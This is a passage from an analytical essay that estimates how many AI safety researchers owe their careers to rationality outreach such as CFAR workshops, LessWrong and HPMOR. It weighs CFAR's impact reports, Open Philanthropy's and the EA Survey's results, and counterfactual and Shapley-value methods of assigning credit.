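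What the totals mean depends heavily on how much of the credit belongs to CFAR. For example, if its average share for the 15 people in the MIRI category were 20%, it would deserve credit for the equivalent of three careers, compared with nine if the share were 60%. CFAR's staff considered a percentage for each person they profiled, so they may have been able to calculate such a total, but they released only the head counts.

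Others objected to the reliance on alumni's self-reports. A commenter on CFAR's 2017 retrospective pointed out that self-reports are notoriously unreliable, that the impact report did not list this among its limitations, and that CFAR was probably trusting the numbers too much. The criticism is fair, because participants had paid thousands of dollars or been given a free place, and many had made friends at the workshop, so they had reason to remember it as important.

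A LessWrong post called *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* made a related complaint. To answer the survey, alumni had to recall what they were doing before the workshop and then build a story about what it had changed. Its author would have preferred standard psychological tests before and after, such as the "Big Five" personality traits or Raven's Matrices, a set of abstract puzzles. Because CFAR had invented the IEI itself, nobody could compare its workshops with any other programme. (The author also wrote that 18% of the participants surveyed had an IEI. The 18% is a share of all alumni, so the share of those who answered would be about twice that.)

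Dan Keys, CFAR's research analyst, replied that CFAR had used standard measures in its 2015 longitudinal study of workshop participants and had found that they became more conscientious and less neurotic. Another commenter looked up the changes, which were about 0.24 and 0.17 standard deviations, small by the usual convention. Keys said that CFAR was still collecting such data. He had left it out of the 2017 report because an average rise in conscientiousness was weaker evidence of alumni's impact on the world than what they were doing. He regarded the standard tests mainly as a sanity check that the workshops had some effect.

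Keys was right about the choice of measure. A mathematician can become more conscientious and stay in number theory, so a personality test can't show how many people moved into AI safety. But the post was right about the problem with memory, which CFAR could easily have addressed. According to another commenter, participants already filled in a long questionnaire before the workshop and another a year later. If both had included the same question about career plans, CFAR could have compared what people intended with what they did, without relying on their memory of those intentions. Participants might still have changed course for reasons unrelated to the workshop.

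When the question of impact came up again later, in *Is there some kind of metric tracking net positive impact*, a respondent could point only to the 2015 study. The respondent added that CFAR had generally been good for its participants but had performed "somewhat poorly on its main goals".

### Later counts

CFAR published new figures in December 2019, again during a fundraiser. This time it started with people working in the field, namely the 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, CHAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI (CFAR, 2019). Of these, 38 (58%) had attended a workshop of some sort, and workshops seemed to have had "some non-trivial causal role" in the careers of at least 15 (23%).

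The two percentages illustrate the difference between attending a workshop and being influenced by it. Up to 23 of the 66 had attended a workshop, but CFAR did not find that it had contributed to their career. Some may have already been researchers when they attended. In November 2017, for instance, CFAR held a workshop for a few MIRI researchers, who would count among the 38 if they were still at MIRI two years later.

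The choice of organisations probably raised both figures. MIRI was CFAR's closest partner, and CFAR said its impact had disproportionately benefited MIRI's research. CFAR chose the five groups because they seemed a natural set, and acknowledged that alignment researchers also worked elsewhere. A survey of the whole field might well have found a smaller share.

The 15 people in the MIRI category in 2017 are a different group from the 15 counted by the end of 2019. The 2017 group included former staff and collaborators, while the 2019 group were all technical researchers then working at one of five organisations. The 2019 count is a reason for caution about the middle estimate of 43. If most of those 43 people had become technical researchers at the five organisations, CFAR should have been able to name many more than 15 by then, especially as it had recruited others in the meantime. The count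 doesn't refute the estimate, because "at least 15" is only a minimum and the others may have found work elsewhere or still been studying.

Most of the new recruits came through AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), the workshops CFAR and MIRI had run together since 2018. By December 2019, 12 graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR thought AIRCS had played a non-trivial causal role in nine of those cases. MIRI had hired six graduates. Three of the 12 had since left their positions (two were internships) and were no longer working as alignment researchers.

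AIRCS is a poor test of whether teaching people to reason leads them into AI safety, because about half of the curriculum was about the alignment problem itself. A former staff member, commenting on a later CFAR announcement, also described the workshops as explicitly a recruitment programme for MIRI and part of an extended interview process, in which staff assessed the participants and the participants assessed MIRI. Such a programme would lead to some participants being hired whether or not it improved their reasoning.

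Salamon has since put the number of people who attended CFAR's events of four and a half days or longer at about 1,800, so the fifteen careers in the 2019 figures give a rate of 0.8% per alumnus. This is lower than any of the three rates from 2017, mostly because it covers only technical researchers at five organisations. The 2019 figures required only a "non-trivial" role, which sounds like a lower bar than the "significant" role required in 2017, although CFAR defined neither term in its published figures.

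The progress report gives only the totals. CFAR said that details of the estimates would follow in a document on its 2019 impact data, and Telleen-Lawton (2019), in *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser*, told readers to expect a post from Keys about metrics. The progress report's author acknowledged that neither CFAR nor the participants had much ability to predict what would have happened if they had never met, and guessed that about half of CFAR's impact had nothing to do with career changes.

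A CFAR staff member made a vaguer claim that same month in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a public question-and-answer session. The staff member wrote that "a good number" of AI safety scientists gave CFAR some credit for their habit of producing clear, explicit knowledge, but not for their entry into the field.

The counting and most of the workshops then stopped. According to Timelines Wiki, Open Philanthropy made CFAR a final grant in February 2020. The pandemic ended residential events a few weeks later. CFAR ran four workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022 and a short one at a summer camp in June 2025. It held its next full workshop in November 2025 and planned another for January 2026 in Texas. CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* reports that the November event "went quite well" but gives no figures on what participants did next, which would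 have meant little so soon afterwards.

The new workshops may not be a good place to look for researchers. Leah, a former CFAR instructor, suggested to Salamon that they were more exploratory than the old approach, which she caricatured as taking in thoughtful, driven people and turning out possible researchers on existential risk. Salamon agreed that the workshops now put more emphasis on being receptive to the world. When CFAR announced them, it said it hadn't yet worked out what data to collect about participants, and asked readers for suggestions.

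## Asking people in the field what brought them there

CFAR's 2019 count started from 66 researchers, but CFAR itself judged how much it had done for them. Open Philanthropy instead surveyed people in the field, in 2020 and 2023. Its staff wanted to know which of their grants were working, so they asked people at length what had shaped their careers. These surveys are the best evidence of this kind, although Open Philanthropy had funded many of the programmes that respondents were judging.

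### Who took the 2020 survey

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy ran the first survey between September and November 2020. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, it was invitation-only, and most invitations went to people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers knew and expected to do an unusual amount of good. They invited 242 people, and 217 took part. Each participant could claim $200, or send it to a charity, for completing the survey, which Rose guesses took about three hours.

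Because so few people refused, the results depend mainly on whom Rose and Zabel invited. Advisers in each field suggested names, and some of them worked at organisations the questionnaire asked about. Leaders of several such organisations, including CFAR and MIRI, also gave advice on the questions. CFAR used the questionnaire itself to learn about its effect on some people it chose, but Rose excluded those answers from the results. The advisers recommended people who were doing well, so the sample included hardly anyone who had tried this kind of work and given it up.

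Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, looked for people who did, or were interested in doing, "longtermist priority work", meaning whatever the Open Philanthropy staff concerned with the long-term future thought most important. In practice that was mostly AI risk, the prevention of engineered pandemics, and building up the EA movement, so the 217 respondents were not all AI safety researchers. Rose sorted them by the kind of work they seemed likely to aim for. The groups included technical AI work, AI policy, and other AI work such as forecasting. A large group had no clear direction, partly because many respondents were young. The technical AI group is not a count of researchers as defined earlier, because Rose assigned people to it by their plans and not by whether they had a job or a grant. The sample was an academic one, as about 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were working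 towards one, and 68% had studied a scientific or technical subject.

Rose also preferred people who had come to the advisers' attention since mid-2017, and thinks that most of the influences they reported affected them between 2015 and 2018. Someone who read the Sequences as they came out and joined MIRI in 2011 would probably not have been invited.

### Four measures of influence

Respondents first wrote down whatever had, since the age of 11, raised their expected positive impact on the world above what was normal for people of similar ability and background. The questionnaire had not yet named any organisation or author. They then picked the four items that had mattered most. Later they saw a list of 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places, rated each one, and chose the three that had helped them most. Rose classed ten of the 34 as rationalist or close to it.

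Rose turned the answers into four measures.

| Measure | What respondents did | Did they see the list of 34? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top factors | Picked the four most important things in their lives, in their own words | No |
| Mentions | Brought something up anywhere in their open answers about what had mattered | No |
| Impact points | Rated how far each of the 34 had helped or hindered them | Yes |
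| Share of top influences | Chose the three of the 34 that had helped most | Yes |

For the impact points, "slightly helped" was worth 1, "helped" was worth 3 and "helped a lot" was worth 10. The three matching answers for harm were worth −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could use each of the two extreme ratings no more than three times. If somebody ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" for the same item, Rose took the average, which is 1. An item's score was its share of everybody's points:

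*share of points = net points given to the item ÷ net points given to all items*

The choice of 1, 3 and 10 points matters a good deal. In an invented example, 60 people say LessWrong slightly helped them, 20 say it helped, and 12 say CFAR helped them a lot. LessWrong and CFAR would each score 120 points. If "helped a lot" were worth 5 points, CFAR would score 60, half as much as LessWrong. But if respondents had to name their three greatest influences, CFAR might easily come first, since the 12 people it helped a lot would name it and few of the 80 people LessWrong helped would name LessWrong.

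Something like this may explain the actual ranking. Yudkowsky's writing was in the top tier, which did well on many of the measures. That tier also included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, which runs the movement's main conferences), local and university EA groups, FHI, and the works of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. Rose noted that one person's writing could match or outdo a whole organisation. CFAR and LessWrong were in a second tier with OpenAI. They scored as high as the top tier on some measures, or some versions of them, and lower on others.

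The tiers understate rationality outreach as a whole, because Rose divided it between several items. Rose listed LessWrong before 2017 and LessWrong since 2017 separately, and told respondents not to credit the forum with what they owed to Yudkowsky's own writing. Rose also split the credit for events that CFAR ran jointly with MIRI, such as the AIRCS workshops, equally between the two organisations, as Anna Salamon had recommended. Shares of points can be added together to give a total for all ten rationalist items, but Rose released only the top ten scorers on each measure, for fear that a low score would damage an organisation's reputation more than the evidence justified.

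Every measure also has a weighted version. Open Philanthropy's advisers weighted each respondent by a rough guess at how much good that person's career would do, and Rose relied mainly on the weighted results. Weighting suits a funder who would rather help one outstanding researcher than three average ones. The unweighted version is better for counting researchers because each person counts once. The two versions usually differed only modestly, but OpenAI did much better with weights because its employees had high weights and tended to credit their employer.

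No item got more than 10% of the points, but Yudkowsky's writing could still have influenced more than 10% of the respondents. The points measure how people divided their credit, and most people had been helped by many things. If all 217 respondents had rated all 34 items as "helped", each item would have under 3% of the points despite having influenced everyone. A backward count needs the share of people influenced, so it cannot use the points.

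The open question about four top factors does give numbers of people, and they are small. Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named CFAR, yet it ranked fourth among all named influences when Rose left out the weights, because the 867 answers were extremely varied. About 62% of them named no particular organisation, piece of writing, meeting place or person, and included things like medical school, a supportive family and a generally altruistic outlook. Rose estimated that 45% to 50% of all the answers were clearly connected with EA or neighbouring ideas. About half of what respondents credited for their usefulness therefore had no clear connection with those ideas, even though Open Philanthropy had picked these people partly for their familiarity with them.

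### How the wording changed the answers

Rose could compare what the same people wrote before and after seeing the list, and the two sets of answers did not agree very well. Local and university groups came first, or tied for first, on the weighted measures from the open questions, but fourth and seventh on the measures that used the list. Open Philanthropy, which had sent respondents the form, moved far more. It came 13th and 15th when respondents had to think of it themselves, and first or second once they saw its name.

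Rose then read the answers of 50 respondents closely. About 20% of them, or ten people, had contradicted themselves. For example, a respondent might name a university group as one of the four most important things in her life and not mention LessWrong. Two hours later, she picks her three greatest influences from the list and includes LessWrong but not the university group. If LessWrong had influenced her more than the group, it should have been one of her original four.

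Rose thought the list was probably the greater source of error because it can suggest an answer. People asked whether CFAR had helped them may instead answer the easier question of whether they like CFAR. But a list can also remind people of things they had forgotten, such as a novel they read at fourteen, which is easy to forget when filling out a long form about one's career. Rose could not tell which effect was larger and recommended giving all four measures about equal weight.

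That is reasonable advice for a funder who wants to compare organisations. The open answers seem safer for estimating how many careers the outreach influenced, since people who name Yudkowsky's essays in an open answer at least remember them as important. Even those answers were not entirely unprompted, because respondents knew who was asking and what the survey was about. And if one in five can reverse their ranking in a single sitting, a difference of a few percentage points between two influences is very weak evidence that one mattered more.

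The ranking also doesn't measure how much people liked what had influenced them. Rationalist organisations and writing drew negative reactions more often than other influences did, even where they scored well overall.

### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy's second survey is more useful for counting because part of it is reported as numbers of people. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives the most common answers from 329 respondents, who again listed, without prompting, the four greatest influences on their careers. Asya Bergal works on the team that paid for much of what they listed, and wrote the post to persuade more people to take up recruiting and training for the field.

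| Influence | Respondents who put it in their top four | Share of the 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone (including 12 who named LessWrong) | 15 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
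| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| ESPR | 7 | 2% |

Yudkowsky's writing had 37 mentions, one fewer than the conferences. That was more than twice as many as the writing of MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, and about three times as many as Bostrom's. But the figure combines the novel HPMOR, the Sequences and Yudkowsky's papers on AI, so nobody can tell how many of the 37 were thinking of HPMOR.

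Four of these items belong to rationality outreach or are close to it: Yudkowsky's writing (37 mentions), Lightcone (15), Alexander's writing (9) and the summer camp ESPR (7). These 68 mentions came from 68 people if nobody named more than one of the four, but from only 37 if everyone who named one of the other three also named Yudkowsky's writing. So between 37 and 68 respondents, or 11% to 21%, put at least one of the four among their greatest influences.

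The overlap is probably somewhere between those extremes. If people's choices were unrelated, about 64 of them would have named at least one. But people who like one of these writers often like another, which would increase the overlap. Neel Nanda, who does AI safety research at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he read HPMOR at 14, found LessWrong through it, and went to ESPR at 17 or 18. If he had given those answers in the survey, three of the 68 mentions would have been his. The limit of four answers per person may have reduced the overlap, because someone who had already named Yudkowsky may not have wanted to use another answer on his forum.

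The range also depends on what counts as outreach. Alexander's blog is rationalist, but much of it is about medicine and politics. The three people who named Lightcone without naming LessWrong may have been thinking of its offices or events. Without Alexander and those three, the upper limit falls to 56 people, or 17%. The lower limit stays at 37 because it is based only on Yudkowsky's writing.

CFAR does not appear in the table, though it had ranked fourth on one measure three years earlier. Its absence is weak evidence about its workshops in 2020 to 2022 and almost no evidence about the earlier ones. Bergal doesn't mention CFAR in the notes on the table, but writes that the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. The pandemic had stopped CFAR's residential workshops for most of that time. A mathematician who went to a workshop in 2016 and changed careers would be unlikely to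 appear in such a sample. The table also lists only common answers, and the smallest number in it is five, so a few people may have named CFAR even though it isn't listed. If four people had named CFAR and none of the other rationality items, the upper limit would rise from 68 to 72, or 22%.

Bergal warned that the sample might not be representative. Open Philanthropy had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that recruited people into the field and so knew their own recruits. Respondents may also have thought of Open Philanthropy's grantees because Open Philanthropy was asking, and 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Both problems would tend to raise the figures for university groups and 80,000 Hours. Because the form had only four places, naming these could have pushed Yudkowsky's writing off some people's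 lists. Open Philanthropy tries to correct for such effects when it uses the data, but the published table is uncorrected.

A limit of four also makes the result depend on how many other influences a person has had. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, gave Bergal seven influences in order of importance. HPMOR came fourth, after an EA group at university, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and a 2022 workshop called Icecone. The novel would have just made his top four, but one more influence ranked above it would have pushed it out. He had read HPMOR and LessWrong at school but did not expect powerful AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism, around 2020.

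The 11% to 21% is also based on answers from people who are not all AI safety researchers. Kidd runs a training programme, so he is not a researcher under the definition used here, but he is the kind of person Open Philanthropy wanted to hear from. Its respondents worked at AI companies and at technical, policy and recruiting organisations, or were promising people at the start of their careers. Some were only "relatively likely" to work on global catastrophic risks. Bergal did not publish how many respondents were researchers or report their answers separately. If half of the 329 were researchers, the share of them who named a rationality item could in principle be anything from none to 41%, depending on whether the people who named one were mostly researchers or mostly organisers. The true share is very unlikely to be near either end, but it can't be worked out from the table alone.

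The survey does establish that at most a fairly small share of these people regarded the outreach as a leading influence, since at least 261 of the 329 named none of the four items. Some of them had surely read HPMOR, and others had joined university groups whose organisers had read it, but a question about the four greatest influences would rarely reveal that.

### Where people first heard the ideas

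In 2020, Rose asked the separate question of how respondents had first heard of effective altruism or "adjacent" ideas, mostly rationality and Bostrom's work on existential risk. Rose read the answers and gave each respondent up to three labels for how they had first come across any of these ideas. About 15% got more than one label.

The labelling required some judgement. If a friend casually mentioned HPMOR, and the respondent loved it and went on to spend a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited HPMOR rather than the friend, roughly because any friend could have recommended the book but no other book would have had the same effect. An investigator who credited the friend would count fewer people as having come through the novel. The choice could affect a fair number of cases, since someone the respondent knew played some part in 79 of the 217 first encounters.

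Rose found that a somewhat larger share of these respondents than of that year's EA Survey respondents had come through LessWrong and HPMOR. Only about 4% had been introduced by courses at school or university, and even fewer by Alexander's blog. The question covered a whole family of ideas, so the people who came through HPMOR had not necessarily learned about AI risk from it.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which is open to anyone in the effective altruism movement. In 2020 it had about ten times as many respondents as Rose's. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reports that 16.3% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from somebody they knew and 12.8% from 80,000 Hours. LessWrong was the most common answer in 2014, at 39.1%, but its share was below 10% by 2024.

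The 39.1% is probably much too high as a measure of the whole movement. The survey's early organizers posted it on LessWrong and in Facebook groups, and one commenter suggested treating the results as a survey of effective altruists on LessWrong. Where a survey is posted can change its results considerably. In 2024, 8.4% of respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism through Alexander's blog, but the figure dropped to 4.6% when Rethink Priorities removed everyone who had reached the survey through a link on that blog.

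Still, advertising probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Sleegers and Moss, in *EA Survey 2022*, found it from one survey to the next and also within the same survey, where people who had joined the movement more recently were less likely to have come through LessWrong. They noted that people who came by different routes may leave the movement at different rates, which could distort the comparison. If early members who came through other channels left more often, LessWrong's share of the early members who remained would be larger than its share of those who originally joined.

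A falling share does not have to mean fewer people, either. Open Philanthropy and others spent heavily on recruiting through other channels, and a commenter on the 2022 results estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent at least $211 million on this kind of community growth. The number of respondents also rose from just over 2,000 in 2020 to more than 3,500 in 2022. If LessWrong's share had fallen from 9% to 6% over those years, to take invented figures, the number of respondents it accounted for would still have risen from about 180 to 210.

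Rethink Priorities also asked respondents what had been important for getting involved, and let them choose as many answers as they liked. LessWrong's share was 44.1% in 2014 and has been around 20% since 2017, so it has held up much better as an influence than as a first introduction. Some people evidently hear about effective altruism from a friend or a careers website and only later find that the forum matters to them, so counting only introductions would leave them out.

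The EA Survey has no separate category for HPMOR. In 2022 it was the most commonly mentioned book after Singer's books and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. In 2024, 111 respondents said that a specific book had introduced them to effective altruism, and five of them (4.5%) named HPMOR. Five is a minimum, because others mentioned HPMOR after choosing LessWrong as their answer.

These figures cover members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom care mainly about global poverty or farm animals. Rethink Priorities broke down the routes by gender, racial identity and level of involvement, but not by whether people did AI safety research. The EA Survey also misses researchers who never had anything to do with effective altruism. Bergal thinks there are more of them than there used to be. Before 2023, many people now doing important AI safety work came to it through effective altruism,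 whereas newcomers today more often encounter AI safety directly. The survey is good evidence that LessWrong has become a less important route into effective altruism, but poor evidence of its importance as a route into AI safety, which the forum's move towards alignment research may have increased.

### Surveys of people in AI safety

The most direct approach would be to survey only AI safety researchers. Apart Research, which organises short AI safety research events, came close by surveying people already engaged with AI safety. It asked them where they had first come across the subject, what they had thought of it then, which arguments they now found convincing, and what their occupation was. Cross-tabulating the answers would have given a count of researchers by where they first came across the subject, which the LessWrong surveys lack.

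Apart expected about 100 responses and intended to publish the results. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone apparently from Apart later described an in-depth survey of 70 people about arguments for AI risk as "basically, 'what converted you'", and offered to share the anonymised results privately with anyone interested. This was probably the same survey. A survey of 70 people could give only a rough estimate. If 20% had named LessWrong, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points in each direction, even if the 70 were a random sample of the field and all of them were researchers.

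One person who gave up on Apart's questionnaire raised a more basic objection. They didn't know when they had first heard about AI safety, because they had picked it up gradually. This is likely to be common among long-standing readers of LessWrong, where AI comes up in the middle of essays on other subjects. A compulsory question about first exposure forces such people to invent an answer or leave, so the survey may lose the respondents whom the outreach affected most slowly.

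AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 self-described alignment researchers in 2024. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that 18% of them led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Those who named an employer included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research, FHI and several training programmes. In principle this is a much better sample for the purpose than either of Open Philanthropy's, because it left out fundraisers and organisers of student groups. About 60% had been involved for less than two years, so most respondents should have remembered clearly how they got into the field.

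Berg and colleagues asked about personality, moral values, political views and the prospects for different kinds of research, but they report no question about what had brought people into the field. They also recruited nearly everyone by posting on LessWrong, so people who never look at the forum had little chance of seeing the invitation. A high figure for contact with LessWrong would therefore have been a result of the recruitment method. Answers to a question about influence would also have been biased, though less so, since researchers who still read LessWrong are more likely than others to have entered the field because of it.

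Other surveys reached different audiences and would have been biased differently. In early 2021 AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, asked people interested in AI safety what information and help they needed. One of the organisers estimated from the timing of the responses that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. If the group had asked what first drew people in, far more would probably have named Miles than Yudkowsky. Most respondents were looking for a way into AI safety work, so few would have counted as researchers.

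## How much of a career to credit to rationality outreach

Some AI safety researchers who say rationality outreach influenced them would have entered the field anyway. Estimating how many entered because of the outreach therefore requires estimating how much it changed each person's chances of doing so.

For one person, the counterfactual effect is the amount by which the outreach changed the chance of a research career. For a group, it is the sum of those changes:

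*counterfactual effect = sum over all people of (chance of a research career with the outreach − chance without it)*

Suppose the outreach raises each of ten students' chance of becoming an AI safety researcher from 20% to 50%. About five become researchers, and all five may sincerely call the outreach a major influence, but its effect is only three researchers (10 × 0.3), because about two would have become researchers anyway. If the outreach put a student off the subject, the drop in that student's chance is subtracted from the total.

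### Four researchers at MIRI

Hardly anyone has published estimates of these chances for named people. The main exception is CFAR (2017), whose case studies describe how some CFAR alumni came to work on existential risk and what they thought they would have done otherwise. Four of these alumni held research posts at MIRI.

Patrick LaVictoire attended a CFAR workshop in 2012 while undecided between academia and data science. It helped LaVictoire decide to leave academia for Silicon Valley and strengthened some existing friendships with people around MIRI. LaVictoire later attended MIRI's workshops, co-wrote a paper and joined the staff in 2015. LaVictoire estimated that CFAR's existence raised the chance of this from about 30% to about 60%, but did not expect to be very good at judging such things.

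The formula gives 0.3 for LaVictoire, which is right only for someone whose later career we don't know. Suppose there are ten people in the same position, and six of them join MIRI with CFAR but only three would without it. CFAR then accounts for three of the six who joined, assuming it put off nobody who would have joined anyway. A list of MIRI's researchers contains only those six, so each of them should count as half a researcher. This gives the same total, three, as counting all ten people at 0.3.

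Jessica Taylor was planning to do machine learning research at Google when she attended a workshop in January 2015. She spent much of it thinking about her career, decided on MIRI, and started there in August. She guessed that without CFAR she would probably still have joined, but later, and put the chance that she would never have joined at between 10% and 50%. Her estimates already take into account that she did join, so they need no adjustment.

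Scott Garrabrant, a graduate student in mathematics, had made progress on some of MIRI's research problems before attending the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows programme. He had a year of his doctorate left and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral job in combinatorics. After the programme he finished the doctorate in five months and joined MIRI that December. He thought that without the programme he would most likely have joined half a year later, but might have taken the postdoctoral job instead.

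Benya Fallenstein had also worked with MIRI before her July 2013 workshop. MIRI had discussed hiring her full-time, but the idea of leaving her doctoral programme felt unbearable, and she couldn't pin down why. Shortly after the workshop, she worked out the reasons in a conversation with a CFAR staff member, saw that she could address them, and made plans to join MIRI. CFAR gives no estimate of what she would have done otherwise. She might have reached the same conclusion by talking to a friend that autumn, or stayed at her university for good.

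| Researcher | What CFAR reports about life without CFAR | Researchers to credit to CFAR |
|---|---|---|
| LaVictoire | 30% chance of joining MIRI, instead of 60% | 0.5 |
| Taylor | 10% to 50% chance of never joining | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Garrabrant | Most likely joins half a year later | 0 to 0.5 |
| Fallenstein | No estimate | 0 to 1 |
| Total | | 0.6 to 2.5 |

(The range for Garrabrant takes "most likely" to mean a better than even chance.)

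Mid-range guesses of 0.3 for Taylor, 0.2 for Garrabrant and 0.5 for Fallenstein would bring the total to 1.5. So CFAR probably deserves credit for one or two of the four careers it influenced. It chose its case studies from alumni whose work was relevant to existential risk, not as a representative sample of everyone it influenced, so the average credit for the others could be higher or lower.

However, these figures are for CFAR alone. All four already knew MIRI's research or the people around it, and Taylor was already part of the Bay Area rationality community. If the Sequences and LessWrong had not existed either, some of the four might never have come across MIRI. CFAR did not ask about that, so the total for rationality outreach as a whole could be well above 1.5. On the other hand, the estimates concern jobs at MIRI, and Taylor had hoped that her work at Google would have some effect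 on AI safety. She might have become a safety researcher there.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, doubted that other people would have filled these posts. He thought MIRI was so short of suitable people from 2013 to 2016 that losing any one researcher would most likely have left it with a smaller team. If he was right, the total doesn't need to be reduced further for replaceability, at least for these four.

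### Careers that started sooner

If Garrabrant would certainly have joined MIRI half a year later, he adds nothing to a count of researchers caused. But MIRI still had six months of his work that it would otherwise have missed. Counting researcher-years takes this into account:

*researcher-years gained = (chance of no research career otherwise × length of the career) + (chance of a later start × length of the delay)*

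With a 20% chance that he would never have joined and a ten-year career, both invented figures, the gain is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 2.4 years. Only 0.4 of those years come from the earlier start. Even a 5% chance that he would never have joined is worth about as much as the half-year, so the total still depends mostly on the hardest number to estimate. The half-year itself is unusually solid, because it doesn't rest only on his impression of the workshop. He had a year of study left and finished in five months. (An earlier start adds to the total only if he doesn't also leave the field earlier.)

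Earlier starts can also mislead anyone who surveys the field on a particular date. Suppose 40 people enter AI safety each year, and the outreach brings each of them in six months early. A survey on any date will then find about 20 more people than it would have without the outreach, even though all of them would have entered the field anyway.

One person's early arrival can bring in others. Soares credited his presence at MIRI to Fallenstein, who had asked after him following a research workshop, and he thought it would otherwise have taken him at least two more years to get involved. If there was an even chance that Fallenstein would not have been at MIRI without CFAR, then CFAR can also be credited with about one of those two years.

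Researcher-years can include people who simply became better at their jobs. Taylor estimated that CFAR had made her 15% to 20% more productive. Soares attributed 5% to 10% of MIRI's research output to what its staff had gained from CFAR. MIRI had six research fellows at the time, so the gain was equivalent to another third to two-thirds of a fellow. Soares's figure is a director's rough guess, but no head count would include this effect.

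*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies the same subtraction to the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day rationality programme for high-school students that included some material on AI safety. Using the Center for AI Safety's models, it estimates a gain of 43 "quality-adjusted research years" for $9 million. One such year is a year of present-day work by an average machine-learning research scientist on a topic as relevant to safety as making models resist inputs meant to fool them.

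The figure of 43 is extremely sensitive to how much one values later research. The modellers' figure for Atlas was 3,100 before they discounted later research and adjusted for changes in productivity over a career and for people leaving AI. They treated research as worth 20% less for each year of delay, so a year of work done ten years from now counts for about a tenth as much as a year of work done today. Most of their inputs were first-pass guesses, which they had not discussed with Atlas's main organisers. The analysis is a useful example of the method, but it is not evidence that Atlas produced any researchers.

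### Why people misjudge what they would have done

Everything so far relies on people's guesses about how their lives would have gone otherwise. Economists have checked such guesses in programmes that chose participants at random, because the people left out show roughly what would have happened to those who got in.

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, studied three American programmes meant to help people into work. They compared participants' opinions about whether the programme had helped with its estimated effect on them. In two programmes, the opinions and estimated effects were essentially unrelated. In the third there was a modest relationship, which the economists thought might be due to a better-worded question.

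Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2020) had looked at one of the three more closely in an earlier paper, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* They found that participants' opinions did not correlate with the programme's effects, but did correlate with how much help people had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had improved since before the programme. People seem to judge from what they can observe, without comparing it with what would have happened if they hadn't taken part.

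A researcher who went to a CFAR workshop can easily overestimate its effect on their career, because the workshop was intense, the change of career came soon afterwards, and the researcher now has a good job. But people often go to such a workshop because they are already thinking about a change. LaVictoire and Garrabrant were both choosing a career when they arrived, so comparing their careers before and after the workshop would mean crediting CFAR with moves they might have made anyway.

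In the interviews behind its 22 profiles, CFAR guarded against politeness by asking about "counterfactual you", but that question doesn't help if people don't know what they would otherwise have done. In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2018) tested a very similar question on entrants to a business plan competition whose winners received $50,000 on average. He asked winners how likely they would be to have a running business if they had lost, and how many employees and how much in sales they would have. They overestimated how much winning had helped on every measure. The combined answers of winners and losers also failed to show which groups of entrants benefited most.

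If CFAR's alumni made the same mistake, even 1.5 researchers out of four is too many. But hindsight can also lead people to give outreach too little credit, because past events often seem inevitable, and a researcher with years in the field may struggle to imagine having done anything else. A long conversation about somebody's actual plans should also produce better answers than a questionnaire about a training scheme. The evidence from job programmes and business grants therefore supports wide ranges rather than a particular correction.

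CFAR was more confident. Its staff were generally surer of how much CFAR had contributed to an alumnus's impact than of how large that impact was, and they found CFAR's contribution easier to judge for career changes than for improvements in skill. A career change is easier to see, but it is just as hard to tell whether it would have happened without CFAR.

### When two influences claim the same person

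Even if we knew exactly what would have happened without each influence on a career, we would still have to decide how to add those influences up. Suppose a student called Tom reads HPMOR, joins a university effective altruism group, and becomes an AI safety researcher.

In one version of Tom's story, either influence would have been enough. Without the novel, the group would still have recruited him, and without the group, he would still have entered the field through LessWrong. Each influence then has a counterfactual effect of zero, although Tom would not be a researcher without at least one of them. In another version he needed both, because the novel made him care about AI and the group found him his first job. Each influence then has an effect of one researcher, and a funder who adds up the reported effects will count Tom twice.

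The second problem, familiar to charities, is that several parties can each claim the whole of the same result. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the example of a woman who donates $1 million after one organisation persuades her to give and another tells her where. If the donation needed all three of them, each can correctly claim to have made a difference of $1 million, but their combined impact is not $3 million. According to the post, the individual claims are right but can't be added together, because each compares the real world with a different imaginary one, in which only that party is missing. To find their combined effect, one has to imagine all three missing at once.

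Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, prefers to replace the individual claims with figures that do add up. Shapley values, which come from the mathematics of cooperation, divide a result among its contributors. The method takes the contributors in every possible order, notes how much each one adds on arrival, and averages the amounts. With two contributors there are only two orders:

*HPMOR's share = ½ × (result with HPMOR alone − result with neither) + ½ × (result with both − result with the group alone)*

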